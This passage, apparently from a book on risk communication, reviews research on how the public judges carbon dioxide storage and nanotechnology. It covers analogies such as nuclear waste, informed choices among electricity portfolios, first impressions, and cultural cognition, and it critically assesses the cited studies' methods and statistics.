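The following table shows ideas about nuclear waste that someone might apply to stored carbon dioxide. It draws partly on *Public and Social Acceptability of Geological Disposal of Carbon Dioxide* (Reiner and Nuttall, 2009), which compares the two.

| Nuclear waste | Does the same hold for stored carbon dioxide? |
|---|---|
| Power stations produce it as an unwanted by-product | Yes |
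| Engineers plan to bury it deep in rock | Yes |
| It must stay there for a very long time | Yes, but mainly to protect the climate |
| Sealed containers surround it | No, only the rock holds the gas in |
| It gives off radiation | No |
| Regulators assume that even a small dose may do harm | No, people are harmed by high concentrations |
| Neighbours bear the risk, while people elsewhere use the electricity | Yes |
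| Somebody has to choose a site and monitor it | Yes |

A resident might reason that buried nuclear waste gives off radiation, that even a little radiation may cause cancer, and that any leak therefore endangers the town. The same conclusion about buried carbon dioxide would be false, because it depends on the radiation. Carbon dioxide makes up a small fraction of one per cent of ordinary air. According to Reiner and Nuttall, people may get headaches at 2.5 to 5 per cent and lose consciousness within a minute at 10 per cent. A slow leak into open air would therefore harm the climate rather than the neighbours, although the gas is heavier than air and could build up in a basement.

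Another resident might reason that the town would bear the risk while others got the benefit, so people would fight over the site. This conclusion doesn't depend on radiation, so it also applies to carbon dioxide. One of Keith's interviewees, who had mentioned both nuclear waste and rubbish, predicted "arguments over where to put it". The later dispute at Barendrecht showed that this prediction was reasonable.

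Some of the differences between nuclear waste and captured carbon dioxide are hard for a non-specialist to guess. Reiner and Nuttall estimate that a large reactor produces about 27 tonnes of used fuel a year, while a coal plant of similar size produces about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 260,000 times as much. Nuclear operators have kept their waste in temporary stores for decades while governments argued about where to bury it. A coal plant with carbon capture could not do this and would need a permanent storage site from the start.

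Nuclear waste and carbon storage are more alike in their politics. In 1976, a British royal commission recommended against a large nuclear programme until someone had demonstrated a safe way to contain the waste. Reiner and Nuttall argue that this gave opponents a way to block nuclear power by keeping the waste problem unsolved. They suggest that carbon storage could make fossil fuels vulnerable in a similar way.

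The choice between "storage" and "disposal" can also mislead people who know the words from nuclear waste. In the nuclear industry, storage is temporary, monitored and often above ground, while disposal means permanent burial. Specialists in carbon capture almost always say "storage" when they mean permanent burial. A resident who knows the nuclear meaning could reasonably infer that someone would eventually retrieve the gas. Reiner and Nuttall think such terms partly reflect the image that a technology's supporters want to create. They follow the usual convention in their text, but their title uses "disposal" for both carbon dioxide and nuclear waste. "Disposal" makes it clearer that the gas will stay underground, but it is also more likely to remind people of nuclear waste.

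### The comparisons people made

Keith grouped the interviewees' comparisons under pollution, rubbish, nuclear waste and chemical waste. When the interviewers asked about sudden "burps" of gas, people mentioned specific disasters. One cited the *Titanic* as proof that experts aren't always right. One person mentioned Three Mile Island and also half-remembered a place in Africa where a chemical had burst into the air and blinded many people.

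This may have been Lake Nyos in Cameroon, where a cloud of carbon dioxide killed about 1,700 people in 1986, perhaps confused with the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which injured many people's eyes. Reiner and Nuttall consider the connection between Lake Nyos and carbon dioxide storage tenuous. Volcanic gas had built up in the lake's deep, still water until something disturbed it, and a storage site in rock has no such body of water.

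Researchers sometimes supply the comparisons themselves. *Burying Carbon under the Sea* (Gough, Taylor and Shackley, 2002) draws on focus groups to explore likely public reactions to carbon storage, and considers how it resembles technologies that had already provoked strong feelings. Such comparisons are a sensible way to anticipate objections, but they can't show which technologies people would have thought of on their own.

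Lock, Smallman and colleagues (2014), in *Nuclear energy sounded wonderful 40 years ago*, describe focus groups on carbon capture and storage held in London in 2012 with environmental activists, planning councillors and members of community groups. Participants' views of the technology depended strongly on wider matters, especially the trade-offs between energy futures. UKERC's archive entry, *UCL focus groups on public views of carbon capture storage*, describes these views as mainly negative and says that participants drew parallels with nuclear power. The remark quoted in the paper's title is about a promise that went wrong, so someone could make it without believing that carbon dioxide is radioactive.

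People's analogies could also make them less worried, as happened in Scotland in 2012, when scientists released carbon dioxide beneath the seabed of Ardmucknish Bay for 37 days. They wanted to learn how to detect a leak and how it would affect marine life. For *Local perceptions of the QICS experimental offshore CO2 release*, Mabon, Shackley and colleagues (2015) attended public events and held seven interviews, four of them with staff of the laboratory that ran the experiment. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of comparison people make than of how common those comparisons are.

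At a public meeting before the carbon dioxide release, one man compared it with the septic tanks that had long drained into the bay. He said people could swim near a sewage outlet without much trouble, so the gas was probably no great problem either. Visitors on the open day thought effluent from a nearby caravan site might do more harm. Another man remembered an American test that had made fresh water undrinkable. Mabon and colleagues think he probably meant a project in Canada, where a farming couple had blamed stored carbon dioxide for gas on their land. Investigators later found that the gas most likely came from natural biological processes, but newspapers gave this less coverage than the original claim. The man at the meeting may also have been thinking of fracking.

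The scientists made their own analogy by using a soda machine to add carbon dioxide to drinking water, to show that the combination was not necessarily harmful. This is true for people, but it is little evidence about shellfish, which live in the water all the time. The septic tank comparison has a similar weakness, since a swimmer might not notice damage to animals in the mud. Communicators have less incentive to check reassuring analogies than alarming ones, but they should check both equally carefully.

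One participant at the meeting questioned an analogy that the whole project depended on. He doubted that results from the bay could be scaled up, because the scientists were "just pumping the gas into the mud", whereas a full-scale site would lie deep under the North Sea. He had no technical training, but he evaluated the analogy well, noticing that the experiment lacked the rock that is supposed to keep the gas in.

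Asbestos and genetically modified food are two obvious comparisons for nanotechnology, and they should be judged differently. The asbestos comparison is about how a material harms the body. It holds for certain carbon nanotubes, as Smita and colleagues pointed out, but tells us little about a rounded particle in a sunscreen. Nanoparticles and modified crops share no such mechanism, so the second comparison is mostly about how companies and regulators behave. *Like artificial trees* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2014) cites research in which people worried about both technologies for similar reasons, including whether they could trust companies and governments, and who would benefit. This doesn't prove that people borrowed their worries about one from the other, since anyone might have the same worries about a new product.

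### Giving people a natural analogy

Corner and Pidgeon's experiment tested what happens when a communicator supplies the analogy. British public discussions of geoengineering in 2010 had given them reason to suspect it could matter. Facilitators had repeatedly called machines that capture carbon dioxide "artificial trees", and had described putting sulphur particles into the stratosphere as no different from a volcano. Participants then tended to prefer the options that seemed more natural, perhaps partly because of these descriptions.

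In the summer of 2013, Corner and Pidgeon had 412 people in the UK read a factsheet about geoengineering online. The factsheet ended with one of two quotations, assigned at random, from an invented expert called Professor North. In one, a carbon-capturing machine "acts like an artificial tree" and reflective particles imitate a volcano. In the other, the expert described the same technologies without mentioning trees or volcanoes. Participants then rated their support for geoengineering on a five-point scale and answered five other questions.

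People who read the natural version were slightly more supportive, a statistically significant difference (*F*(1, 408) = 4.5, *p* < 0.05). Which version they read explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in support. The standardized coefficient of 0.103 corresponds to a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the answers followed a bell curve and the groups were equal in size, a randomly chosen reader of the natural version would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the wording made no difference. The differences on all six questions were in the same direction, but a combined test of the three general questions, including the one about support, found no significant effect.

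Even this small effect may not have come from the natural analogy, because the industrial description in the other version may have put readers off. That version mentioned "a chemical process and large industrial machinery" and hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. Corner and Pidgeon acknowledge that the word "inject" was not neutral, but the problem is not limited to that word. A third version, without trees or heavy machinery, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

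Corner and Pidgeon expect natural analogies to have a much larger effect in everyday discussion, where people hear them repeatedly. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, and in everyday discussion people also hear opponents' comparisons. The experiment also didn't test which inferences readers drew. The volcano comparison is physically sound, since eruptions cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. But eruptions aren't chosen, and their cooling soon fades, whereas a government that wanted lasting cooling would have to decide to add particles and keep adding them. Someone could learn the physics correctly from the volcano and still miss the main political questions.

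### Errors to correct or lessons to keep

One view is that communicators should treat such analogies as errors, which is reasonable when a false inference would change what someone does. A person who thinks smallpox is about as dangerous as chickenpox may turn down a vaccine, and a person who thinks carbon dioxide is radioactive may oppose a storage site for a reason unrelated to its real risks.

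Experts also reason by analogy, as when they extrapolate from uranium miners to families exposed to radon, so analogy itself can't be the mistake. According to Gentner, experts are better at recalling cases that have a similar underlying structure. They also know more facts they can use to check an inference.

The opposing view is that people use analogies to apply what they have learned about institutions. Reiner and Nuttall draw on the sociologist Brian Wynne, who argued that judging a technology means examining the organizations that run it as well as its design. They also describe focus groups in two Californian communities. People in Rio Vista, where landowners had received royalties from natural gas, were more open to carbon storage. Residents of Thornton distrusted further projects because of a bad experience with water treatment. That experience may help them judge whether a developer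 will keep its promises to a small town, though not whether rock will hold gas.

Lessons about institutions can also be wrong, since a different company under a different regulator might treat Thornton better. People are also more likely to remember a technology that failed badly than one that worked without trouble for 40 years, so the examples that come to mind are a poor guide to how often experts' promises fail. One failure is a good reason to ask for independent monitoring, because it shows that confident experts can be wrong, but it doesn't show that the next project will fail.

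An analogy to a familiar technology seems more likely to mislead people about physical hazards than about how institutions will behave, but a single remark can contain both kinds of inference. A researcher who codes "it's like nuclear waste" as a misconception may discard a sound prediction about siting, while coding it as a legitimate concern may leave a false belief about radiation uncorrected. The interviewer can avoid both errors by asking how the new technology is like nuclear waste.

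The answers could also improve the message. Gentner notes that when people compare two cases, differences between matching parts tend to stand out. Brochure writers could therefore compare carbon dioxide with nuclear waste, explaining that both need a site and long monitoring but only nuclear waste is radioactive. They would have to test the brochure first, because some readers might remember only that it mentioned nuclear waste.

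## Explaining carbon capture alongside its alternatives

Comparing carbon dioxide with nuclear waste can help people picture what would be underground, but to judge whether storing it there is a good idea, they also need to know what a country would do instead. Palmgren and colleagues' interviewees wanted to discuss carbon capture alongside other ways of cutting emissions, so the Carnegie Mellon group later asked people to choose among ten ways of meeting Pennsylvania's future demand for electricity, only two of which involved carbon capture. The Dutch information-choice questionnaire had offered six options, but all of them were forms of carbon capture.

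### Ten fact sheets

*Informed public preferences for electricity portfolios with CCS and other low-carbon technologies* (Fleishman, Bruine de Bruin and Morgan, 2010) reports the first study, with 60 people from community groups in Pittsburgh. The details below come from a 2009 draft, *Public Preferences of Electricity Portfolios with CCS and Other Low-Carbon Technologies*, which has results from 54 people.

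Four of the ten options were coal plants. "Traditional" plants burn powdered coal, while "advanced" ones turn the coal into gas first, and each kind came with or without carbon capture. The other options were natural gas, nuclear, wind, solar, biomass, and using less electricity through greater efficiency. Each option's fact sheet covered the same 12 points, including cost, safety, noise, reliability and effects on land. Using the same points made it harder to describe the risks of one technology in detail and skip those of another. Separate sheets compared all ten options on pollution and on cost, given as a monthly electricity bill with a range for uncertainty.

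The researchers asked 11 people without technical backgrounds to read the material aloud and say whatever came to mind. They revised it after every few interviews, and experts rechecked it. Bruine de Bruin, Mayer and Morgan recall in *Developing communications about CCS* (2015) that readers asked how long each kind of plant would last. The experts hadn't listed lifespans separately because they had already allowed for them in the cost. Readers also found ten sheets too much to take in at once, so the team presented them one at a time.

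The group followed only part of the mental-models procedure. For the later version of the materials, they identified common misconceptions mainly from published research instead of new open interviews.

### What people chose

The researchers asked participants to imagine advising the governor of Pennsylvania after Congress passed a law limiting carbon dioxide from new power plants. Participants read the sheets at home, ranked the technologies and answered 15 true-or-false questions. They then attended a two- to three-hour workshop, where the researchers went over any question someone had got wrong.

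The average score on the questions was 90 per cent. If participants guessed when they didn't know and half of their guesses were right, this score suggests that they knew about 80 per cent of the answers (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). They answered at home, presumably with the sheets within reach. They took no test before reading, so the score doesn't measure how much they learned.

Participants ranked efficiency first, followed by nuclear power, advanced coal with carbon capture, and wind. Solar came seventh and traditional coal with carbon capture eighth. At the workshop they also ranked seven ready-made mixes, each of which would release 70 per cent less carbon dioxide than building only traditional coal plants. (A later paper by the group gives the target as 50 per cent, but the mixes in the draft fit 70.) After discussion, they ranked the mixes as follows.

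| Rank | Mix |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% advanced coal with capture, 21% nuclear, 20% gas, 17% traditional coal, 10% wind, 7% efficiency |
| 2 | 83% advanced coal with capture, 17% advanced coal without |
| 3 | 48% gas, 20% advanced coal with capture, 13% wind, 13% efficiency, 5% traditional coal, 1% solar |
| 4 | 66% gas, 13% efficiency, 10% wind, 6% biomass, 5% solar |
| 5 | 66% gas, 34% wind |
| 6 | 70% nuclear, 30% traditional coal |
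| 7 | 81% traditional coal with capture, 19% traditional coal without |

Fleishman and colleagues conclude that informed people preferred diverse mixes. The ranking supports this only partly, since the second-ranked mix consisted entirely of advanced coal plants. The nuclear mix came sixth, although nuclear power had come second on its own. That mix was also 30 per cent traditional coal, which people liked least, so the ranking can't show whether they disliked relying so heavily on nuclear power or disliked the coal.

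The sheets also used the labels "Traditional Coal", "Advanced Coal" and "Advanced Nuclear", and the researchers acknowledge that more neutral names might have produced different preferences. This is a serious problem for the carbon capture result, because the technology did well under one coal label and badly under the other.

At the end of the workshop, participants rated the burial of carbon dioxide from coal plants by itself. The average rating was 4.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is only slightly favourable. The researchers call the overall pattern "reluctant acceptance", meaning that people did not much like carbon capture but preferred it to several of the alternatives.

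They also report that people's ratings of carbon capture alone were not significantly correlated with how they ranked it. But with 54 people and a strict threshold, even a correlation of 0.3 would not have been significant. A later online study, *The role of initial affective impressions in responses to educational communications* (Bruine de Bruin and Wong-Parodi, 2014), found a correlation of 0.35 between people's feelings about carbon capture and their preference for it over six other options. The two questions therefore seem to measure related but different things, and a newspaper could report either lukewarm or fairly strong support depending on which one it chose.

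### Building a mix with sliders

In *Informed Public Choices for Low-Carbon Electricity Portfolios Using a Computer Decision Tool*, Mayer, Bruine de Bruin and Morgan (2014) let 69 people in the Pittsburgh area build their own electricity mixes, because seven ready-made mixes left out most of the possible combinations. Participants moved sliders to change each technology's share and immediately saw the effects on carbon dioxide emissions, electricity bills, health costs, land use and water use.

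The program accepted only mixes that would supply an extra 60 terawatt-hours a year and release at most half as much carbon dioxide as adding plants in Pennsylvania's existing proportions. The existing mix was about 50 per cent traditional coal, 35 per cent nuclear, 14 per cent gas and 1 per cent wind. If coal counts roughly as 1 unit of carbon dioxide, gas as half a unit, and nuclear and wind as zero, the existing mix releases 0.57 units (0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5) and the limit is about 0.285. An all-gas mix would release 0.5 and fail, while half gas and half nuclear would release 0.25 and pass.

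Participants again averaged 90 per cent on a true-or-false test, this time with 24 questions, and 93 per cent on a test of whether they could operate the program. They strongly agreed that they had learned a great deal. The most common mix combined efficiency, nuclear power, gas, coal with carbon capture, and wind. Thirty-one per cent of participants chose it before the group discussion and 38 per cent afterwards.

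Participants' choices changed little during the session, except that they gave efficiency a larger share after the discussion. Mayer and colleagues interpret this stability as a sign of informed opinion. It is better evidence than quick ratings from people who have just heard of a technology, but a single session of about three hours is weak evidence of what people would think a year later, or if a company wanted to store gas under their own town.

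### Who decides what is on the list

Comparing options makes the experts' work much harder. A brochure that covers 12 points needs 12 entries for carbon capture alone, but 120 for ten technologies. The entries must also be comparable, even though some technologies have operated for decades and others exist mainly in engineering studies. Experts who agree about how gas might leak from rock may still disagree about the future cost of solar power, and in a comparison that disagreement affects what people think of carbon capture.

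Mayer and colleagues took figures from engineering models, government agencies and an investment bank, and brought together experts in several of the fields to discuss the calculations. They noted in the materials where experts disagreed. They still had to make choices that could favour one option over another, and they acknowledge that these probably introduced some subjectivity. For example, they kept the sheets simple by counting only the carbon dioxide released at the power plant. This probably made coal with carbon capture look better than it should have compared with wind, because mining and transporting coal also releases carbon dioxide.

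The program's rules mattered at least as much as the numbers. Whenever a participant added wind or solar power, the program added the same capacity in gas plants to cover periods without wind or sun. It also capped efficiency at 20 per cent of the mix and plants burning coal with biomass at 18 per cent. As a result, nobody could meet the target without gas, nuclear power or coal with carbon capture. Participants could not choose wind power with batteries, and those who opposed gas drilling had a reason to avoid wind. Shale gas drilling was spreading around Pittsburgh at the time, so Mayer and colleagues suspect that some participants did avoid wind for this reason.

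These rules were defensible as engineering, because without them people might have chosen mixes that would cause blackouts. But it is misleading to say that informed citizens reached the same conclusion as energy experts, since the experts had already ruled out many of the alternatives. Three of the seven mixes in the first study were modelled on work by the Electric Power Research Institute, which helped to fund that study. This doesn't show that the institute influenced the results, but a critic could reasonably ask who else had proposed a mix.

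British findings give another reason for caution. *A comparison of public preferences for different low-carbon energy technologies* (Yu, Reiner and colleagues, 2023) found that people in a representative survey were far more likely to choose wind than carbon capture or nuclear power. Those respondents had not spent hours reading fact sheets. But *Carbon reduction scenarios for 2050*, by Chatterton, analysed the choices of 10,983 users of a British government simulation and found that they also preferred renewable energy to the other low-carbon sources. These users had volunteered, so they may have been unusually keen on renewables, but their choices still suggest that a realistic exercise doesn't necessarily lead people to the mix chosen in Pittsburgh.

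Researchers can reduce this problem by letting the audience propose options before experts calculate the figures. They also need to rebuild the list of options for each place. When Scheer, Konrad and Scheel repeated the design in Germany for *Public evaluation of electricity technologies and future low-carbon portfolios* (2013), they gave participants information on 12 technologies instead of ten.

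### When people see a one-sided appeal first

Participants in Pittsburgh read balanced material before anyone tried to persuade them. Bruine de Bruin and Wong-Parodi tested the opposite order with online volunteers from eight states with coal-fired power plants. They adapted the sheet on coal plants with carbon capture but left out the sheets on the other technologies, so the experiment can't show whether comparing options would have worked better.

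In the first study, 251 people rated their feelings about carbon capture before and after reading the balanced sheet. People who started out more positive tended to remain so, especially if they considered themselves fairly well informed. In that group, a difference of one standard deviation beforehand went with a difference of 0.57 afterwards, compared with 0.21 among the rest.

The second study shows more about cause and effect because the researchers created the first impressions themselves. They asked 320 people who said they knew little about carbon capture whether nature, the economy or their state's independence mattered most to them. Each person then read one sentence on that topic, randomly chosen to be for or against the technology. On the economy, for example, the sentence was either "CCS will create construction jobs" or "CCS will not create construction jobs". Participants wrote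 a sentence or two about it and then read the balanced sheet.

After reading the sheet, people who had seen the favourable sentence still felt more positive about carbon capture than those who had seen the hostile one, and they judged the sheet's contents more favourably. But the two groups did about equally well on a knowledge test, so a communicator who measured only knowledge would have missed the difference.

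The researchers conclude that people kept their first impressions because they interpreted the sheet in line with those impressions. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the impressions lasted. The researchers measured interpretation by asking people to rate each topic on the sheet from very negative to very positive, which is close to asking them again how they felt about the technology.

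Keeping a first impression can also be reasonable. Someone who reads that carbon capture will harm nature, and then reads a balanced sheet, has read one more claim against it than someone who read only the sheet. But an unsupported sentence should carry little weight, and the researchers describe its effects as relatively small. They measured those effects within the same session, so the impressions may have faded by the following week.

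### Whether to start early

Bruine de Bruin and Wong-Parodi infer that educators should reach people before they form strong feelings based on little information. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues add that silence can make people suspect someone is hiding important facts.

The experiment supports this advice only indirectly. It showed that the effect of a one-sided appeal can persist after people read balanced information, but not that reading balanced information first protects them from a later appeal. To test that, the researchers would have needed other groups who read the balanced sheet before the appeal. If the gap between the favourable and hostile groups had been smaller in that order, there would have been a good case for providing balanced information first.

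The main objection to starting early is that balanced information can turn out to be wrong, and if first impressions last, the mistakes will too. In the Pittsburgh work, for example, the first study's sheets described solar power as nearly five times as expensive as the other options, and the computer program used current costs without allowing for future savings. Both exercises concerned plants to be built over the next 25 years, and solar power has since become far cheaper. Anyone who concluded that solar would always be unaffordable was wrong, even though the information was accurate at the time. Early information could also divide people along cultural lines, even if it was correct.

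Waiting to inform the public is also risky, because advocates and opponents may reach people first. If a company is about to propose a storage site, residents will form an impression with or without a balanced brochure, so even imperfect information is probably better than letting a campaign inform them first. The case for informing people early is weaker when no decision is near, few people are discussing the technology and the main numbers are likely to change.

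Experts may also delay talking to the public because they overestimate opposition to carbon capture and see little point in starting a conversation. Xenias and Whitmarsh (2018), in *Carbon capture and storage (CCS) experts' attitudes*, cite research in which European energy professionals assumed that about 75 per cent of the public opposed carbon capture, when surveys put the figure at around 25 per cent.

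First impressions can also change. Xenias and Whitmarsh describe the American Big Sky project, where communities at first opposed carbon storage but became much more supportive after the organizers explored their reasons and involved them in choosing the site. This is evidence for sharing decisions with communities rather than only giving them information, and it suggests that engagement can sometimes work even when it starts late.

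Communicators who start early can reduce the risk of entrenching mistaken views by focusing on facts that are unlikely to change, such as how carbon capture works and who would approve a site. They can also date the cost figures and say which ones they expect to revise. None of these studies tested whether readers are as likely to remember that a figure is provisional as they are to remember the figure itself.

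## Early public engagement on nanotechnology and the effect of balanced information

Nanotechnology is a better test of early public engagement than carbon capture, because governments and researchers set out to involve the public before most people had heard of it. The results of these studies seem to conflict. People who spent half a day discussing nanotechnology in small groups came away hopeful and not very divided, while Americans who read two balanced paragraphs about it on a screen became more divided along the lines of their values. None of the studies followed the mental-models procedure, although one German project began with open interviews.

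### Moving the discussion upstream

Upstream engagement means discussing a technology with the public while it is still in research and its uses are undecided. The British think tank Demos spread the idea with a pamphlet after the dispute over genetically modified food. By the time the British public argued about modified crops, companies had already developed them, and the main question left was whether to accept them. Supporters of upstream engagement wanted people to discuss a technology early enough to ask whether anyone needed it, who would own it and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

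In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the safety, environmental, ethical and social issues that nanotechnology might raise. According to Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an account of the British experience, the working group included a philosopher, a social scientist and a member of an environmental organization as well as scientists. The group also held two in-depth workshops on the public's hopes and concerns.

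In its 2004 report, the group concluded that regulators should treat nanoscale forms of a material as new chemicals. According to *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011), a review of later research, the group also warned of possible parallels with biotechnology and nuclear power, so it wanted researchers to find out what the public thought. It preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" because applications such as a stain-resistant shirt and a drug capsule have so little in common.

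Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, examined the inquiry as a case of upstream engagement. The public played a rather small part in it, through two workshops, and for some uses the discussion was already late, since consumer products were reaching the shops within a few years.

Pidgeon and colleagues say that upstream engagement is not mainly meant to inform people, and certainly not to persuade them that the risks are unproblematic. They also suggest that taking part may create a worry that would not otherwise exist. People who are questioned at length about the dangers of nanoparticles could reasonably conclude that such dangers exist.

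### Half a day of discussion

Pidgeon, Harthorn and colleagues (2009), in *Deliberating the risks of nanotechnologies for energy and health applications*, ran four parallel half-day workshops, two in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. In each country, one group discussed energy and the other discussed health and human enhancement. The two countries had reacted very differently to genetically modified food, so the researchers had reason to expect a similar split over nanotechnology.

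The groups in both countries talked more about benefits than risks. Their views differed more by topic than by country, and they were more positive about energy uses than health uses. Scientist Live quotes Barbara Harthorn, one of the researchers, as saying that people who saw an urgent need for new energy technologies expected large benefits and less risk, regardless of the materials, processes or environmental risks. These people judged the technology by whether the world needed it rather than by the factors a toxicologist would put in a diagram.

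The 2011 review reports that participants in both countries seemed to rely on a general idea that "new technology" usually benefits society. Their concerns were mostly social, such as whether they could trust the organizations in charge. Harthorn's slides for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, describe people's mental models of nanotechnology risks as "absent or ill-formed", with analogies used in their place. If so, comparing these participants' views with an expert diagram would mostly have measured their attitude to technology in general.

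British jurors reached similar conclusions in the NanoJury, in which randomly selected members of the public questioned expert witnesses. openDemocracy reports that the jurors saw potential benefits in healthcare and renewable energy but called for better labelling and safety testing. One juror, a taxi driver from Halifax, said the word "nano" had meant nothing to him at first.

Results varied across 18 deliberation projects in Europe and North America, according to a review cited by Pidgeon and colleagues. Several projects found strong support for nanotechnology, including an American study in which most participants still thought the benefits outweighed the risks after several hours of discussion. In others, people were ambivalent and became no less so as they learned more. Some participants doubted that government and industry would represent the public's interests, or that anyone needed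 the products.

### Favourable opinions with little behind them

Surveys from the same years also found the public favourable towards nanotechnology, but most respondents knew almost nothing about it. Satterfield and colleagues (2009) reviewed 22 studies from North America, Europe and Japan. In the 11 surveys with comparable questions about familiarity, just over half of the respondents said they knew nothing about nanotechnology, although the figure ranged from 25 to 71 per cent.

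People who expected more benefit than risk from nanotechnology outnumbered those who expected the opposite by three to one. But in the nine surveys that asked for this comparison, an average of 44 per cent were unsure. Dividing the other 56 per cent three to one gives 42 per cent who expected more benefit and 14 per cent who expected more risk. It would therefore have been accurate to report either that three-quarters of people with an opinion favoured nanotechnology or that fewer than half of the public did.

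Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009), in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology*, describe a study for Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment that examined the reasons for such opinions. Researchers interviewed 30 people individually and held two group discussions with ten people each. They used the results to design a telephone survey of 1,000 people aged 16 to 60, conducted in September and October 2007.

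In the survey, 67 per cent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks and 33 per cent thought the opposite. Yet hardly any of the interviewees could explain how nanotechnology worked, even when pressed. They drew their ideas from shrinking electronics and from self-cleaning surfaces, which Germans know as the "lotus effect". Simons and colleagues conclude that people viewed nanotechnology favourably out of hope and fascination, and saw little risk because they had no frightening images to associate with it. Some interviewees became uneasy when they compared loose particles with asbestos or fine dust.

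The favourable view also depended on the product, which a question about nanotechnology in general would not have shown. People were less accepting of products that came closer to the body, and most rejected nanotechnology in food. At a German consensus conference, in which lay people study a subject and write a joint opinion, participants accepted nanoparticles in sunscreen because better protection might prevent skin cancer, but they did not think making ketchup easier to pour was worth any risk.

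### Two paragraphs on a screen

Many commentators had noticed that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it, and inferred that everyone else would like it too as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this prediction against a rival one based on cultural cognition, people's tendency to judge risks according to the values of the group they identify with. According to this theory, people who admire free markets resist claims that industry is dangerous because accepting them would justify restrictions on business, while people who blame industry for inequality readily believe such claims.

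The team surveyed about 1,850 American adults online in December 2006. They used 12 questions to place each person on a scale from hierarchy (a preference for clear ranks and authority) to egalitarianism, and another 18 to place them on a scale from individualism to communitarianism, which gives more weight to the common good. Combining the two scales gave four types.

Everyone read a neutral sentence or two saying that nanotechnology works at the scale of atoms and molecules and can give materials unusual properties. About 1,500 people read nothing more. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits and a paragraph on risks, in random order. The benefits paragraph listed uses including stain-resistant clothing, faster computers, sunscreens, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The risks paragraph said that research was not conclusive, but that some materials might be harmful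 to breathe in or might damage the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security.

Respondents then chose one of four answers, from "the risks will greatly outweigh the benefits" (1) to "the benefits will greatly outweigh the risks" (4). The midpoint is 2.5. The average answers were as follows.

| Group | Without the two paragraphs | With the two paragraphs |
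|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The overall average barely changed, contrary to the prediction that support would grow. But compared with people in the same group who had not read the text, hierarchical individualists who read it were more favourable and egalitarian communitarians who read it were less favourable. Among people who had not read the text, egalitarian communitarians were more favourable than hierarchical individualists by 0.08, a difference small enough to be chance. Among those who had, egalitarian communitarians were less favourable by 0.24.

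These shifts are modest: 0.16 is equivalent to 16 people in every 100 moving one step along the scale, such as from "slightly outweigh" to "greatly outweigh". Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that people with egalitarian or communitarian values tended to see the risks as greater once they had the information. That claim is stronger than these averages support, because the egalitarian communitarians who read the text were still, on average, just on the favourable side of the midpoint.

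The table also supports only part of the theory. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical people to play down technological risks, but hierarchical communitarians moved towards seeing nanotechnology as risky by exactly as much as egalitarian communitarians. The division was mainly between individualists and communitarians. The evidence that hierarchs and egalitarians moved apart was weaker, passing only a lenient statistical test.

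### How the same text can widen a gap

Two people can read the same text and reasonably end up further apart in their views if they weigh its parts differently. In a hypothetical example, two readers both start with odds of 1 to 1 that the benefits will prove greater than the risks.

The first reader trusts industry. The list of benefits triples this reader's odds in favour of nanotechnology. The warnings sound like the usual alarm about business and reduce the odds by only a third. The odds are now 3 × 2/3 = 2, or 2 to 1, which is a 67 per cent chance that the benefits are greater. The second reader distrusts industry. The benefits sound like advertising and raise the odds by only half, but the warnings cut them by two-thirds. The odds are now 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, or 1 to 2, which is a 33 per cent chance. The average of the two chances is still 50 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at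 the average would think the text had no effect.

Neither reader has necessarily made a mistake. Someone who remembers several false alarms about new products has a reason to discount another warning, and someone who remembers companies hiding a danger has a reason to discount their promises. Cultural cognition is the stronger claim that people's values determine how much weight they give to information, so that they believe whatever suits their picture of a good society. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because people who admire free markets probably also remember different cases than other people do. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* reports a related criticism that the theory does not define culture clearly and conflates it with values, worldviews and political ideology.

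Better evidence about this particular material might persuade readers who discount a warning because of past false alarms, but it may have little effect on those who discount the warning because it threatens their values, until a communicator presents the evidence differently.

### Why the people who knew most were the most favourable

Among people who had not read the two paragraphs, 81 per cent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. Kahan told Pew Charitable Trusts that pollsters who concluded from this that familiarity reassures people were "confusing cause with effect".

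People who worry less in general probably also tend to read about new technologies. The best evidence for this is that people familiar with nanotechnology saw less danger than others in nuclear power and genetically modified food, and also in mad cow disease, private gun ownership, pornography and gay marriage. Reading about nanoparticles is very unlikely to have made anyone calmer about mad cow disease.

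Kahan and colleagues found that men, white people, people with more education and individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a strongly individualistic white man with a doctorate had a 63 per cent chance of being familiar with it, compared with 10 per cent for an African American who was average in other respects.

This explains at least part of the link between familiarity and support, but it doesn't prove that learning has no effect. Together, the characteristics predicted familiarity only weakly, and a hierarchical outlook on its own was associated with less familiarity. Participants also read only two paragraphs, while enthusiasts read about a subject for months or years. The experiment does show that a brief introduction won't make the general public resemble the enthusiasts.

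### What the experiment can bear

Some of the differences could be due to chance, because the roughly 350 readers were split into four types averaging fewer than 90 people each, and the team tested many comparisons. For example, the gap between white and Black respondents widened from 0.35 to 0.74, more than any cultural gap did. Kahan and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory because race and worldview are correlated, but it is hard to see why a correlate of worldview should matter more than worldview itself.

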